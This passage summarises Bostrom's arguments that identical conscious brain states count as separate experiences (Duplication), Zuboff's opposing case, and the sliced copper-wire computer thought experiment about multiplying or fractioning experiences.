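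Bostrom gives several arguments for Duplication. Torturing someone is no less wrong because an exact copy of her brain is already in the same pain somewhere else. The universe may also well be infinite. If so, chance has probably already produced every possible state of a human brain somewhere, and under Unification we could never add a pleasure or a pain to the world. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing an experience tonight because it entered a state that no other brain was ever in, and stop two minutes later because it entered one that already existed.

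Zuboff was the only opponent Bostrom found in print. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping matter between them a little at a time. If you are one of the brains, there seems to be no point at which you move, but at the end you are on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person you are, and that there could still be two experiences throughout, one at each end of the table.

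Bostrom's arguments make Duplication much more plausible than Unification. A designer still worried about Unification could make each circuit's state slightly different from the others, though this might use extra energy.

In an idealised case, however, duplication could double the amount of pleasure without using any more power. Bostrom imagines slicing every wire and component of a conscious copper-wire computer lengthwise by inserting a thin layer of insulation. No current was crossing that plane, so the same current flows as before. But there are now two computers, each able to work without the other, and Bostrom concludes that there are two experiences instead of one. A designer could repeat this until the wires were too thin to work, so the pleasure from one kilowatt would depend partly on how finely the designer could slice them.

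Bostrom also considers insulation that sometimes lets a signal across. He argues that in some such cases there could be a fractional number of identical experiences, more than one but fewer than two. If so, a device could contain a fractional number of pleasures.

The sliced wire is also a problem for the view that only active causal links matter. The insulation changed only what would have happened if one half had failed, so on that view it shouldn't have created a second experience. Either there is still only one experience after the halves have become separate computers, or there were already two in the original wire. If there were two, it is hard to see why there weren't ten, since we could have imagined slicing the wire into ten.
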